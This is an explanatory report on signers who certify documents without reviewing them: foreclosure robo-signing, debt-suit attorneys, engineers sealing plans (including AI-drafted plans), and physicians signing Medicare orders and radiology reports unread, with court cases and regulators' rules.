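The rule about evidence applied to the paragraphs Stephan did not read and the attachments he did not see, but the rule about pay would not have affected him, since he testified that his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed. Cox found that the company had the stronger incentive, because paying one person to sign cost GMAC less than training enough employees who knew the loans. The outside lawyers earned a flat fee per case, so time spent talking to a witness reduced their profit, and servicers paid bonuses to the fastest firms. GMAC later told Congress that it had added staff to handle foreclosure documents.

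Prosecutors didn't convict any senior executive of the five servicers over the affidavits. Brown was convicted over forgery at a contractor. Forgery is easier to prove than a bank executive's knowledge that an employee swore falsely about a loan file.

### Were the errors only technical?

The servicers argued that they had foreclosed on the right people, though with badly prepared papers. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said, "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house." Thomas Marano, who ran mortgage operations at GMAC's parent company, told Congress that its review had so far found no foreclosure on a borrower who was not in default.

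Good evidence supports part of this. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 large servicers in late 2010 and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. They also found that the servicers could generally document their right to foreclose, though a small number of sales should not have gone ahead. Bradbury herself had stopped paying. In January 2011 Massachusetts's highest court overturned a foreclosure because the bank couldn't document that it held the mortgage, but one of the justices wrote that there had been no apparent "actual unfairness" to the homeowners.

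Besides confirming the default, a court in a foreclosure case needs to know how much the borrower owes, whether the servicer sent the required warnings, and who owns the loan. Ownership matters because a homeowner who loses a house to a company that doesn't own the loan may still owe money to the company that does.

Cox found several errors of this kind. Seven weeks after his deposition, Stephan certified in another Maine case that GMAC owned a loan that actually belonged to Freddie Mac, a government-backed mortgage company. In a New York bankruptcy case, JPMorgan Chase admitted that it had never owned a loan it claimed to have transferred to Deutsche Bank. It then made a similar claim about a loan in Maine and withdrew it when Cox objected. ProPublica found an assignment dated July 2010 that Stephan had signed as an officer of Ameriquest, a lender that had closed in 2007. GMAC acknowledged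 that he had no authority to sign for Ameriquest. Cox also cites a newspaper report that GMAC brought three successive foreclosures against an Ohio homeowner who had not defaulted.

These examples can't establish how common the errors were, because Cox represented homeowners, and he and his colleagues saw cases that somebody had decided to fight. He estimated that servicers lost more than 75% of the summary judgment motions that Maine's volunteer and legal aid lawyers opposed, which shows that many of the affidavits failed once a lawyer examined them. Those homeowners weren't necessarily up to date with their payments, since a case goes on toward trial when a servicer loses such a motion. Cox also estimated that fewer than 6% of the Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer could get one.

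In their file review, the regulators' examiners did not reconstruct each loan's full payment history, so they could have missed payments that a servicer had credited wrongly and fees that it should not have charged. Stephan's check against the database would have missed the same errors.

The 2011 settlements were supposed to close this gap by having outside consultants review foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. By January 2013 the consultants' fees had themselves become a scandal. That month the regulators stopped most of the reviews before they were finished and instead had the servicers pay more than four million borrowers, whether or not anyone had found an error in their files. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most borrowers were in default, but not Marano's stronger claim that the false affidavits had concealed no wrongful foreclosures.

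### Lawyers who sign lawsuits in volume

According to Paltrow, Lawrence Buckley, who managed a Dallas law firm, testified in 2011 that he let other lawyers there put his electronic signature on sworn bankruptcy claims he had never seen. One was a request to let Deutsche Bank take a woman's house in the Bronx. Buckley's lawyer saw nothing wrong with the arrangement because Buckley directly managed the lawyers who used his signature.

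Bulk signing reached its largest volumes in consumer debt suits. Companies buy unpaid credit card accounts in bulk, often receiving little more than a spreadsheet of names and balances, and hire law firms to sue. Software turns each row into a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Staff check the complaint against other databases, and then a lawyer signs it. As in foreclosure, most people sued never respond, and the court enters judgment against them without a trial.

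The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors from falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court in New York applied this to a lawyer who had let a collection agency print his signature on form letters. He had approved the wording but had not looked at the debtors' files or decided who should receive a letter. The court held that the letters were misleading because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about that debtor's case. Courts now call this requirement "meaningful attorney involvement".

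In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), a New Jersey law firm's computer records showed that a lawyer had spent four seconds reviewing the complaint against Daniel Bock before approving it. He had gone through 673 complaints that day. The firm pointed to earlier screening by its staff and software, but the federal judge held that this didn't make up for the lawyer's missing review, because he had signed the complaint.

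The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, brought a larger case against Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia firm, in 2014. It alleged that the firm had filed more than 350,000 debt suits in the state from 2009, and that one lawyer had signed over 130,000 of them in two years. If he worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing but these suits, he had less than two minutes for each. The firm settled without admitting the allegations, paid a $3.1 million penalty, and agreed not to sue without specified records of the debt.

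Unlike Bradbury, a debtor can use the doctrine to bring a claim over the missing review itself, even when the debt is real. Its weakness is that no court has fixed how much involvement is meaningful. In 2018 a federal judge in Ohio ruled against the Bureau in a case about another firm's collection letters because the Bureau had not proved that the firm's lawyers lacked meaningful involvement.

### Bulk signing after the settlements

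Bulk signing continued into 2011, although the servicers said it had stopped in 2010. Paltrow found that at least six people already identified as robo-signers, including Bly, each signed thousands of mortgage assignments in the first half of 2011. The president of the Mortgage Bankers Association conceded that some servicers "continue to cut corners". GMAC pointed out, however, that the signer of an assignment needs only the owner's authority and doesn't swear to any facts about the loan. Thousands of signatures on assignments are therefore weaker evidence of false certification than thousands of signatures on affidavits.

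Since December 2011, a mortgage servicer has had to file a notice in bankruptcy court when the monthly payment of a homeowner in bankruptcy changes, and somebody has to sign it under penalty of perjury. In a March 2015 settlement with the Justice Department, JPMorgan Chase acknowledged filing more than 50,000 notices that the signers had not reviewed for accuracy. More than 25,000 of those were signed in the names of people who had left the company or had no part in checking the notices. Chase was one of the five servicers in the 2012 settlement, and all of these notices date from after the robo-signing scandal.

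## Engineering plans sealed without supervision

Unlike a foreclosure affidavit, which sets out facts that can be checked against a file, an engineer's seal on structural drawings vouches for judgments that few people outside the profession could check, such as whether a steel connection will hold. A building department's plan checkers compare the drawings with its code before it issues a permit, but they don't redo the design. They accept it largely because a licensed engineer has vouched for it.

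Under the Missouri statutes that applied to the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, an engineer who sealed one document became responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a signed and sealed statement disclaiming responsibility for the other documents. Sealing plans that he had neither prepared nor personally supervised was a misdemeanor. The Missouri Court of Appeals described the aim as "professional accountability by a specific individual certified engineer" in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

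### What responsible charge demands

Responsible charge of a design requires control over the work, not just a willingness to take the blame for it. The California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Professional Engineers Act* (2025) defines the term as "independent control and direction" of the work and says it does not refer to financial liability. The National Society of Professional Engineers, a US membership body, requires the engineer to be active "from conception to completion". Under its definition, which appears in the ethics opinion *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, someone who only reviewed the drawings after others had prepared them does not have responsible charge.

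The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors explains in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) what supervision requires day to day. The engineer must have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress, not only at the end, and must know the project well enough to answer questions about its engineering decisions. The engineer should also keep the calculations, drawings and data that would prove this to the board.

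This test is hard on an engineer who takes over a half-finished project. In one Missouri dispute, an architect refused to seal his plans until he was paid another $17,000, so the client hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, instead. Bird reviewed the architect's plans, made the changes needed for the planning commission's approval and sealed every page. Nobody claimed the final plans were substandard, but the state board still sought to discipline him under its reading of the statute on seals, according to Ott Law's *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*.

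New York allows engineers to seal other people's plans if they write a thorough evaluation of them and keep it for six years. In *Reilly v. Board of Regents*, a 1998 appeal available on FindLaw, Reilly had sealed two sets of renovation plans for a building on Long Island but had written only one evaluation, dated a week before the earlier set. He had not sealed the evaluation or made clear whom it was for. New York's approach seems fairer to an engineer like Bird, who comes to the plans late but reviews them carefully, and it gives a board a document to inspect. But the evaluation can become a formality too, as Reilly's apparently did.

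### How a seal gets onto somebody else's drawings

Plan stamping usually starts with someone who can draw plans but can't get a permit with them, such as an unlicensed designer or an out-of-state firm with no engineer licensed where the building will stand. An engineer who is licensed there sells them a seal. The plan checker can confirm that the license is valid but can't tell from the sheet whether the engineer supervised the work.

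In April 2020 a homeowner in La Habra Heights, California, who wanted to build a workshop on a steep slope advertised for an engineer on the freelancing website Upwork. The designer he hired owned an engineering company but had no license. According to the California board's formal complaint of 2023, *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Manouchehr Hakhamaneshi*, the homeowner submitted the company's plans to the city in June 2020 under the seal of Hakhamaneshi, a licensed civil engineer with an office hundreds of miles to the north. Hakhamaneshi and the designer did not sign an agreement making him the company's supervising engineer for specified projects until August. The city returned the plans with comments in January 2021 and returned a revised set in March. The homeowner submitted plans again in May, and every version carried Hakhamaneshi's seal.

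The designer then quit and refunded $2,300 in fees. The homeowner turned to Hakhamaneshi as the engineer of record, and complained to the board when he didn't help. The board's executive officer accused Hakhamaneshi of incompetence and of aiding unlicensed practice. The officer described the drawings as incomplete and "amateurish in appearance" and found no evidence that Hakhamaneshi had inspected the site. Hakhamaneshi settled, conceding that the board could establish a factual basis for the charges.

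California fined Manouchehr Hakhamaneshi $2,000 in June 2022, partly for aiding unlicensed practice. Less than three months later, he signed plans for solar panels on a Minnesota house he had never visited. He worked from the contractor's photographs, according to the Minnesota Board of Architecture, Engineering, Land Surveying, Landscape Architecture, Geoscience and Interior Design's *In the Matter of Manouchehr Hakhamaneshi* (2024). The plans showed roof trusses, but the roof had two-by-four rafters, and nothing indicated that anyone had analyzed whether it could bear the panels. The panels would have covered 64% of the roof. When coverage exceeds 33%, the state code requires 36 inches of clear space on each side of the ridge as a fire precaution, but the plans showed 18. Soon after the contractor began drilling, the owner found wet insulation in the attic.

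Hakhamaneshi's office apparently drew the Minnesota plans itself, so the case is more about careless work under his own seal than about selling his seal to a stranger. He told the board that his office had checked the photographs against the drawings and emailed the plans back "like we normally do for all of our projects". If that was the routine, his office presumably handled other roofs the same way, but the order covers only one house and gives no count of others.

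Rooftop solar jobs are small and similar, so a company can take on many of them. In *PE stamp fees*, a post on an electrical trade forum, Arias asked what an engineer should charge to stamp residential solar plans for a company with slightly more than 50 jobs a month. Nothing in the post suggests that he meant to skip the review. But if each plan set took three hours to review, 50 of them would take 150 hours, a full month's reading for one reviewer in the ten-person office described earlier.

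A Florida case involves far more documents, though it concerns alleged forgery. ENR's *Florida Board*, a construction trade magazine report, describes a 724-count complaint against a man. The state engineering board accuses him of using his father's seal to sign off on inspections after his father died in 2018. The projects included a nine-story apartment building in Miami Beach. If the allegations are true, those inspections had no accountable signer, much like the mortgage papers that DocX workers signed as Linda Green.

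### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Jack Gillum was president of G.C.E., the firm responsible for all structural engineering on the Hyatt Regency, and the hotel's structural drawings carried his seal. His employee Daniel Duncan, also a licensed engineer, did the work under Gillum's direct supervision. On paper, this arrangement met the requirements of responsible charge.

Two of the walkways across the hotel lobby hung one above the other from steel rods. In the original design, six rods ran from the roof down through the fourth-floor walkway to the one on the second floor. Each walkway had its own connections to the rods, so the fourth-floor connections carried only the fourth-floor walkway. The connections had no backup, so if one failed, the structure would collapse.

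Duncan and the steel fabricator, Havens Steel, each left the design of these connections to the other. Duncan said he had intended Havens to design them, as was common practice, but Havens took the drawings to mean that the engineer already had. Duncan's preliminary sketches included load information missing from the final drawings, so even a diligent reviewer with only the final drawings would have lacked it. The connections as drawn did not meet the city's building code. Gillum sealed the drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had.

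Havens then ran into fabrication problems and proposed two sets of rods. The first would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the second would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. This doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections. A G.C.E. technician asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one set to two. Duncan answered that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He also assured an architect that it was safe, although he had apparently not done the calculations. G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of every connection of this type, but nobody did one.

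The engineers had another chance to check the walkways when the lobby roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner and architect asked G.C.E. to check the design of the entire lobby for an extra fee, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

On July 17, 1981, about a year after the hotel's completion, the fourth-floor connections failed and both walkways fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people.

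The Missouri licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found Duncan grossly negligent. It found Gillum responsible for Duncan's failures and grossly negligent himself for sealing the unreviewed drawing. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineeers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses* reported that the board's eight members voted unanimously in January 1986 to revoke both men's licenses. The board also revoked the firm's certificate.

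Gillum argued on appeal that he should not lose his license over Duncan's negligence. The court held that an engineer cannot delegate responsibility for a project he has sealed, and that an industry custom of leaving connections to fabricators could not override the statute. It also said that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had not fallen, because they breached their duty once the defective design was in the building.

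The rule against plan stamping would not have prevented this collapse, because Gillum sealed the work of Duncan, whom he had the authority to supervise. He didn't use that authority on the part of the design that failed.

### Sanctions and the price of a seal

Boards have been much milder where nobody was hurt. Wisconsin's board reprimanded a Milwaukee engineer in 1972 for stamping plans for a Knights of Columbus clubhouse, according to records from the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing. *Professional missteps*, an article by Wier, a lawyer at a company that sells compliance services, describes a New Jersey engineer who submitted a subconsultant's traffic signal drawings under his own seal. The subconsultant was also licensed, and the Wisconsin complaint named another licensed engineer as the real designer, which may explain some of the leniency.

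| Work the engineer sealed | Payment ordered | Effect on the license |
|---|---|---|
| Clubhouse plans, Wisconsin, 1972 | None | Severe reprimand |
| Two sets of renovation plans, New York, 1998 | $1,000 | One year's probation |
| Traffic signal drawings, New Jersey | $500 | None reported |
| Three versions of workshop plans, California, 2024 | $7,500 for the board's costs | Revocation, stayed during 35 months' probation |
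| Plans for one solar roof, Minnesota, 2024 | $7,000 | Reprimand and a stayed revocation |

An engineer under a stayed revocation keeps the license as long as he or she meets the board's terms.

None of these rulings states the engineer's fee for the seal, so comparing the penalties with income requires an assumption. At $100 per plan set and 50 sets a month, an engineer would earn $5,000 a month from stamping. The New Jersey fine would equal the fees from five seals. Hakhamaneshi's two payments in 2024 total $14,500, less than three months of that income. Losing the license would cost the engineer $60,000 a year in stamping fees, plus any earnings from other work. Losing the license is therefore a far greater threat than the fine, though its deterrent effect also depends on the chance of getting caught.

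The California board's 2024 decision required Hakhamaneshi to pass a college engineering course, an ethics course and an exam on the state's rules. It did not require anyone to check the plans he sealed in the meantime. California's regulations, as Justia reproduces them, also allowed the board to impose a stricter form of probation, in which a second engineer must review the offender's work and initial beside every seal.

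Boards sometimes punish paperwork errors more heavily than missing supervision. Wier reports that the Texas board fined an engineer $4,800 and gave him a two-year probated suspension for leaving his firm's name and registration number off engineering documents. States set different penalties, so the comparison with New Jersey's $500 is loose. Still, a board can see on the page that a number is missing, but it has to investigate to prove a lack of supervision.

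One state board's order can also lead to orders in other states. Minnesota will revoke Hakhamaneshi's license automatically if California lifts its stay. After Missouri revoked Gillum's license, the Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988) accepted the surrender of his registration there. An engineer who stamps plans for many states could therefore lose several licenses, provided that each board learns of the others' orders.

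### How boards learn of violations, and what plan checks catch

A disciplinary case begins with a complaint, often from a client, a building department, a competitor or another engineer, according to *Professional Engineer Disciplinary Actions*, a guide from the training company PDH-Pro. The Hawaii Board of Professional Engineers, Architects, Surveyors, and Landscape Architects has no authority to investigate complaints and sends them to a separate state office. That office accepts anonymous tips about unlicensed work, but anyone filing a formal complaint must identify themselves.

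The people who know most about a stamping arrangement have little reason to report it, because the designer and the engineer both profit and the client gets a permit. The California homeowner complained only after his designer quit and the engineer failed to help. If the city had approved the first set of plans, he might never have learned who had supervised them. Boards therefore mostly see the arrangements that went wrong for some other reason, and their orders can't be used to estimate how common plan stamping is.

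They also can't show that seals usually fail. Most engineers may well design what they seal, and those who do so properly leave no disciplinary record. Other people check the work too. La Habra Heights twice rejected sealed plans. In 2013, Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, described the case of a structural engineer who submitted plans for a commercial kitchen hood. The county inspector rejected an unsealed set and then at least three sealed revisions. He found at least a dozen violations and concluded that the designer lacked the most elementary knowledge of hoods. The state board suspended the engineer for a year and fined him $1,000.

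In both cases, the plan checkers stopped a bad design despite the seal. But the complaint that reached the licensing board in Hoke's case came from a contractor who said the engineer hadn't paid him, not from the inspector who had repeatedly rejected the plans. A building department can reject bad plans without reporting the misuse of a seal to the board.

Plan checks also have limits. A checker could have found the narrow fire setback from the Minnesota plans alone, but would have had to look at the roof to find the rafters.

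Firms' own reviews can catch what an outsider would miss. At G.C.E. the internal check partly worked, because the technician asked about the change that doubled the load, but Duncan dismissed the question. Insurers have a reason to care about such reviews because they may have to pay when a sealed design fails. Like the boards, though, they mostly hear about the designs that cause trouble. The seal is probably most useful when it adds one person's responsibility to these other checks. It is much weaker when the people doing those checks take it as proof that the checking is already done.

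### Sealing designs that software produced

NSPE's ethics board applied the responsible-charge test to AI in Case 24-2, about a hypothetical environmental engineer whose mentor has just retired. The engineer uses AI software to draft a report on groundwater contamination, then checks the key facts against professional journals and revises the wording. The engineer also uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure and seals them after only a cursory review. The client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans.

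The board concluded that the engineer had properly directed and controlled the report, but faulted the engineer for omitting citations and uploading the client's private information. It held that sealing the plans was unethical because the engineer had not maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output. It compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the result and accept it only after understanding it.

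This reasoning is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition, under which reviewing finished documents is not enough. The engineer supplied the report's source material and refined the prompts, but most of the work that satisfied the board was checking the draft after the software had written it. The board also relied partly on errors the client found to infer that the engineer had reviewed the plans poorly. If the plans had been correct, the same cursory review would have been much harder to detect.

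The board concluded that engineers need not tell clients they used AI unless a contract requires it, although it wrote in its discussion that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure. Its view of computers has otherwise changed little. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design software, and in a 1998 case it condemned an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking.

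State boards have mostly extended their existing rules to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool that its rules do not directly ban. North Carolina's board has stricter guidelines, which require licensees to control all the data that goes into the software, use only data that a licensee has verified, and be able to reproduce the output without AI. Under the guidelines, licensees should not use AI on a project in a field where they lack established competence. These requirements would rule out the CD-ROM business model, but an engineer could be able to reproduce a design and still never check it. The guidelines call for regular review of AI output but do not specify how long the review should take or which calculations it should cover.

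The American Council of Engineering Companies' *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024) claim only that human review "may reduce or eliminate" the publication of mistakes. According to Building Enclosure, the national council of architects' licensing boards includes reassessing "responsible control", the architects' counterpart to responsible charge, on its list of AI questions.

AI may also make plan stamping harder to prove. In the California case, the board could point to an unlicensed man who had done the design. An engineer who types a request into a drafting program involves no other designer and can claim to have prepared the drawings personally. To show that the approval was nominal, a board would need evidence of what the engineer did between receiving the drawings and sealing them. North Carolina's record-keeping rule is therefore more useful here than its general oversight requirement.

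## Medical orders, scans and charts signed unread

Computer systems often record how long a physician takes to approve an order, a kind of evidence that engineering boards tend to lack. Federal prosecutors have used these records against physicians who signed orders for patients they had never met.

### Twenty-six seconds for a brace

Medicare, the US federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays for a knee brace or a genetic test when a physician signs an order saying that the patient needs it. David Becerril, a physician licensed in Washington State, signed these orders for a company called Real Time Physicians between February 2018 and September 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coeur d’Alene Physician Found Guilty in Telemarketing Medicare Fraud Conspiracy* (2025) describes the scheme. Telemarketers contacted older people and obtained their personal details and Medicare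 numbers. Real Time then prepared prescriptions containing false medical information, which made it look as if Becerril was treating these people, and he certified them through an internet portal. Real Time sold the signed prescriptions to testing laboratories and equipment companies, which billed Medicare and shared the proceeds.

Becerril spent an average of 26 seconds on each prescription, earned $20 for each one he signed, and never declined any. He had no contact with the patients. Some were dead, and others were missing the limb that the brace he prescribed was meant for. A phone call to each patient's home would have caught both errors.

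Real Time paid Becerril a little over $37,000, or $20 each for about 1,850 prescriptions. At 26 seconds apiece, he spent less than 14 hours reviewing them over 19 months. Giving each one 15 minutes would have taken about 24 hours a month, which many physicians could fit around another job. Unlike Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC, Becerril had time to review what he signed, but working at that pace would have cut his pay from about $2,770 an hour to $80.

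In September 2025, a jury convicted him of 16 counts of conspiracy, fraud and false statements. On July 8, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, and he must pay $1.25 million in restitution, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Coeur d’Alene Physician Sentenced to 40 Months Imprisonment* (2026). Real Time's former owner, Marc Sporn, had already received 14 years.

Volume had more to do with the case of David Young, a Texas emergency physician. When he began signing brace orders for a company called Sunrise Medical in 2017, he testified, he phoned each patient for 15 to 45 minutes. As the number of patients grew, Sunrise told him that its own medical staff would examine them and that he need only review the charts and sign. No medical staff examined the patients. Young was eventually signing 25 Sunrise prescriptions in 20 to 30 minutes. At another company, Momentum,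 he signed two or three orders for genetic tests a minute, and the owner told him that the speed "looked shady". Young replied that he phoned the patients first and signed all the orders later.

David Young argued that he didn't know the charts were false, and the head of one company admitted lying to every doctor he worked with, including Young. The jury convicted Young anyway, and he received ten years in prison. The Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States of America v. David M. Young* (2026). The judges said Young committed fraud by certifying to Medicare that patients needed the braces and tests when he didn't know whether they did. The jury also heard evidence that he was more than careless. He gave two of the companies his login so that their staff could fill in diagnoses, and he kept signing after a patient's relative complained of fraud.

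An expert on braces testified that even if everything in the charts was true, they held too little information to show that a patient needed a brace, so spending longer on them wouldn't have been enough. An honest reviewer would have had to examine the patient, get more information or refuse to sign. Young earned $15 to $30 per chart whether or not he approved the order, so he had no direct reason to approve a bad one, but he earned more per hour by deciding quickly.

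Two more physicians pleaded guilty after investigators timed their approvals. Muna Orra frequently signed within seconds of opening a patient's file, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio Doctor Ordered to Pay Nearly $1M for Facilitating Fraud on Medicare*. Oluwatobi Yerokun often took less than a minute, according to *Missouri physician guilty of rubber stamping orders for 2,184 Medicare, Medicaid patients* in Becker's ASC Review.

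| Physician | Time from opening to signing, or signing rate | Pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becerril | 26 seconds on average | $20 per signed order | 40 months in prison, $1.25 million restitution |
| Young | 20 to 30 seconds per genetic test, 48 to 72 seconds per Sunrise order | $15 to $30 per chart | 10 years in prison, $26.6 million restitution |
| Orra | Frequently a few seconds | Not reported | 5 years' probation, $997,641 restitution |
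| Yerokun | Under a minute in many cases | $20 per signed order | Guilty plea, with a maximum of 5 years in prison |

Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Sets Aside Doctor's Healthcare Fraud Convictions* (2025) reports that, in a similar case, a federal appeals court vacated Ankita Singh's convictions because of three errors at her trial. One was that the judge had let non-expert witnesses tell the jury that a provider must personally examine a patient before deciding that certain equipment is necessary. As with Utah's warrant logs, a short review time doesn't establish how much review was required.

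### Radiology reports and the missing image views

A hospital without a full-time radiologist can send its X-rays and scans to a company that interprets them remotely. Rajashakher Reddy, a radiologist, owned one in Atlanta that issued as many as 1,500 to 2,000 reports a day. Technicians called radiology practice assistants looked at the images first and drafted reports, although they weren't qualified to make a diagnosis. A radiologist was then supposed to study the images, reach independent conclusions and sign the report. The hospital received the report under the radiologist's name, and the patient's doctor used it to make a diagnosis or plan treatment.

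Federal prosecutors accused Reddy of ghost reading. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011), he let the assistants interpret most of the images, since he could hire them for a fraction of a radiologist's pay, and signed their work as his own. The company's image system logged who opened each image. Investigators counted 71,512 reports signed in his name over eight months but found that he had viewed an image only 5,840 times, or about once for every 12 reports. He would have had to complete nearly 300 reports a day with no days off. In a 12-hour day, that leaves less than two and a half minutes to study the images, dictate the findings and sign each report.

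Investigators also compared the signature times with his travel and found that dozens of reports had been signed electronically in his name while he was on airplanes without internet access. Prosecutors said employees had signed them with his password, on his instructions.

In January 2008 the government subpoenaed the access logs from the company. According to prosecutors, Reddy told employees to destroy the logs and make new ones showing that he, not the assistants, had viewed the images. Employees testified that they did so and gave the government the false logs. In 2011 a jury convicted Reddy of most of the fraud charges and of falsifying records, and a judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

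In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Rajashakher P. Reddy* (2013), three appeals judges vacated all of those convictions and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly kept the jury from hearing a defense expert. Their opinion also describes problems with the logs, which the company's technology director, a prosecution witness, called "junk". The system recorded views through the company's main server in Atlanta but missed those made through separate servers at client hospitals, and Reddy said he spent long periods working at one of those hospitals. For another radiologist who had worked there, the logs recorded only 64 views against about 7,077 reports.

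Employees had watched Reddy sign reports too fast to have been opening the images, but this may also have had an innocent explanation. The woman who typed his dictation testified that she returned finished reports in large batches, so he might have studied the images hours earlier and needed only to sign. An assistant, Mike Lowery, recalled July 4, 2007, when the logs recorded 26 views and 253 signed reports. He called the figure of 26 "ridiculous" because Reddy had been correcting his drafts all day.

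These objections most weaken the count of 5,840, which nobody should now treat as the number of images he saw. They don't explain the reports signed during flights as well. Those signatures show that somebody else could use his name, though there were only dozens among tens of thousands, and he could in principle have read some of the images before takeoff. If Reddy did order the false logs, he presumably feared what the real ones showed, but logs that left out much of his work would also have worried an innocent man. The appeals judges called the government's circumstantial evidence strong.

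The excluded expert, radiologist Benjamin Sacks, had re-read 1,060 of Reddy's reports and agreed with 1,053. He considered six of the seven disagreements minor. The defense argued that relatively untrained assistants couldn't have been so accurate, so a radiologist must have looked at the images. The high agreement is reasonable evidence of that but well short of proof, since many X-rays may be easy enough for an experienced assistant to describe correctly. Sacks had also partly chosen which reports to read, and only 336 of them came from the period covered by the charges.

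The government presented no evidence that any patient was harmed. Sacks's review is some evidence that none was, because he found no report that completely missed something a competent radiologist would always catch. But a sample of 1,060 reports can miss rare errors. Even if he had picked them all at random, finding no complete misses would be statistically compatible with a rate of 0.28%, or about 200 among the 71,512.

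### Co-signing charts under state rules

Physicians usually co-sign a colleague's chart because a state law or hospital policy requires it, not because a company pays them for the signature. The colleague may be a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe), a physician assistant, or a resident (a doctor still in training). The colleague sees the patient, decides on treatment and writes the note. The physician signs the note afterwards, often when the patient has already gone home.

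Many states have required far less than a reading of every chart. Saint Louis University's *Non-Physician Practitioner (NPP) Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants* (2015) explained to the university's clinicians that in Missouri a physician had to sign at least 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts, and at least 20% of those in which the patient got a controlled substance such as a narcotic. Every two weeks, the nurse practitioner had to submit charts and the physician had to visit to review the nurse practitioner's services, but the state didn't define what that review involved.

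Georgia concentrates the physician's time on riskier cases. Zivian Health, which summarizes these rules for clinicians, lists a quarterly review of every controlled-substance record, a yearly review of 10% of the others, and a review of every case with a bad outcome within 30 days. The state's statute, in Justia's *2021 Georgia Code* (2021), also required a physician to evaluate or examine each patient on controlled substances at least once a quarter. Seeing the patient can reveal problems that a chart review would miss because the nurse practitioner never wrote them down.

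Indiana requires physicians to review a random sample of at least 5% of the charts of patients who received prescriptions, according to Zivian Health's *Nurse Practitioner Collaboration Requirements in Indiana*. If a nurse practitioner sees 80 such patients a week, the physician must read at least four of those 80 charts, which takes 20 minutes at five minutes each.

Such a small sample will miss most individual mistakes, but it can reveal habits. If one chart in five shows too many narcotics, a physician who reads four random charts a week has a 97% chance of seeing at least one such chart within a month.

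Reviewing a sample of charts works only if the sample is random and the physician reads it. Saint Louis University considered software that would send charts to a physician's electronic inbox and record each one as reviewed when the physician clicked "Done". One version would send every chart and let the physician choose 10% to mark. A busy physician could choose the shortest charts and click "Done" without reading them.

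Medicare requires more than a physician's signature to pay the full physician rate for a visit shared with a nurse practitioner. The university told its physicians that they could bill at that rate only if they saw the patient in person and documented their own part, and that writing "seen and agreed" under the nurse practitioner's note wasn't enough. If the physician had only reviewed the record, the university had to bill under the nurse practitioner's number, at 85% of the rate.

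### Supervising physicians in court

In Indiana, a nurse practitioner named Dena Barger paid John Collip, a family physician, to oversee her prescribing. Their agreement required him to review at least 5% of her charts every week, and he admitted that he never did. He had similar agreements with 11 or 12 other nurse practitioners while working 90 hours a week in his own practice. If each of the 12 or 13 had sent him four charts a week, reading them would have added over four hours to his workweek.

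In early 2009 Barger prescribed methadone, Xanax, a hydrocodone painkiller and other drugs to Robert Ratts, who had a history of depression, suicide attempts and drug abuse. Ratts died that March of pneumonia complicated by the mixture of drugs. His mother sued Collip, who had never met Ratts or seen his records.

In *Collip v. Ratts* (2015), the Court of Appeals of Indiana held that Collip owed Barger's patients reasonable care in carrying out the agreement. The judges reasoned that without this duty, a physician would be safer never looking at a chart, because he could always say he hadn't seen the one that mattered. They assumed the legislature hadn't meant physicians to be "mere rubber stamps". But a physician who reads the required sample and finds nothing troubling has met the duty, even if the nurse practitioner then harms a patient. The court decided only that Collip had a duty, and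 left open whether his failures had caused the death.

Collip had looked at a limited selection of Barger's notes and become concerned about how many narcotics she prescribed. He suggested a seminar on the subject but never followed up, and he kept the agreement in force even though ending it would have stopped her from prescribing. He noticed the problem even from this limited review, so reading more notes might have changed little unless he had also acted on what he found.

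Anika Moore, an obstetrician in Massachusetts, agreed in 2018 to supervise a California nurse practitioner, Sarah Erny, without pay. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital physicians, reports that Moore only skimmed their agreement and never reviewed any of Erny's patient records, though she said she made herself available for questions. Moore believed that Erny worked alongside other physicians, but Erny had opened her own practice, where she prescribed controlled substances such as testosterone. Moore agreed to a $25,000 civil penalty without admitting fault. A district attorney, not a medical board, brought the case, which involved no claim that a patient had been injured.

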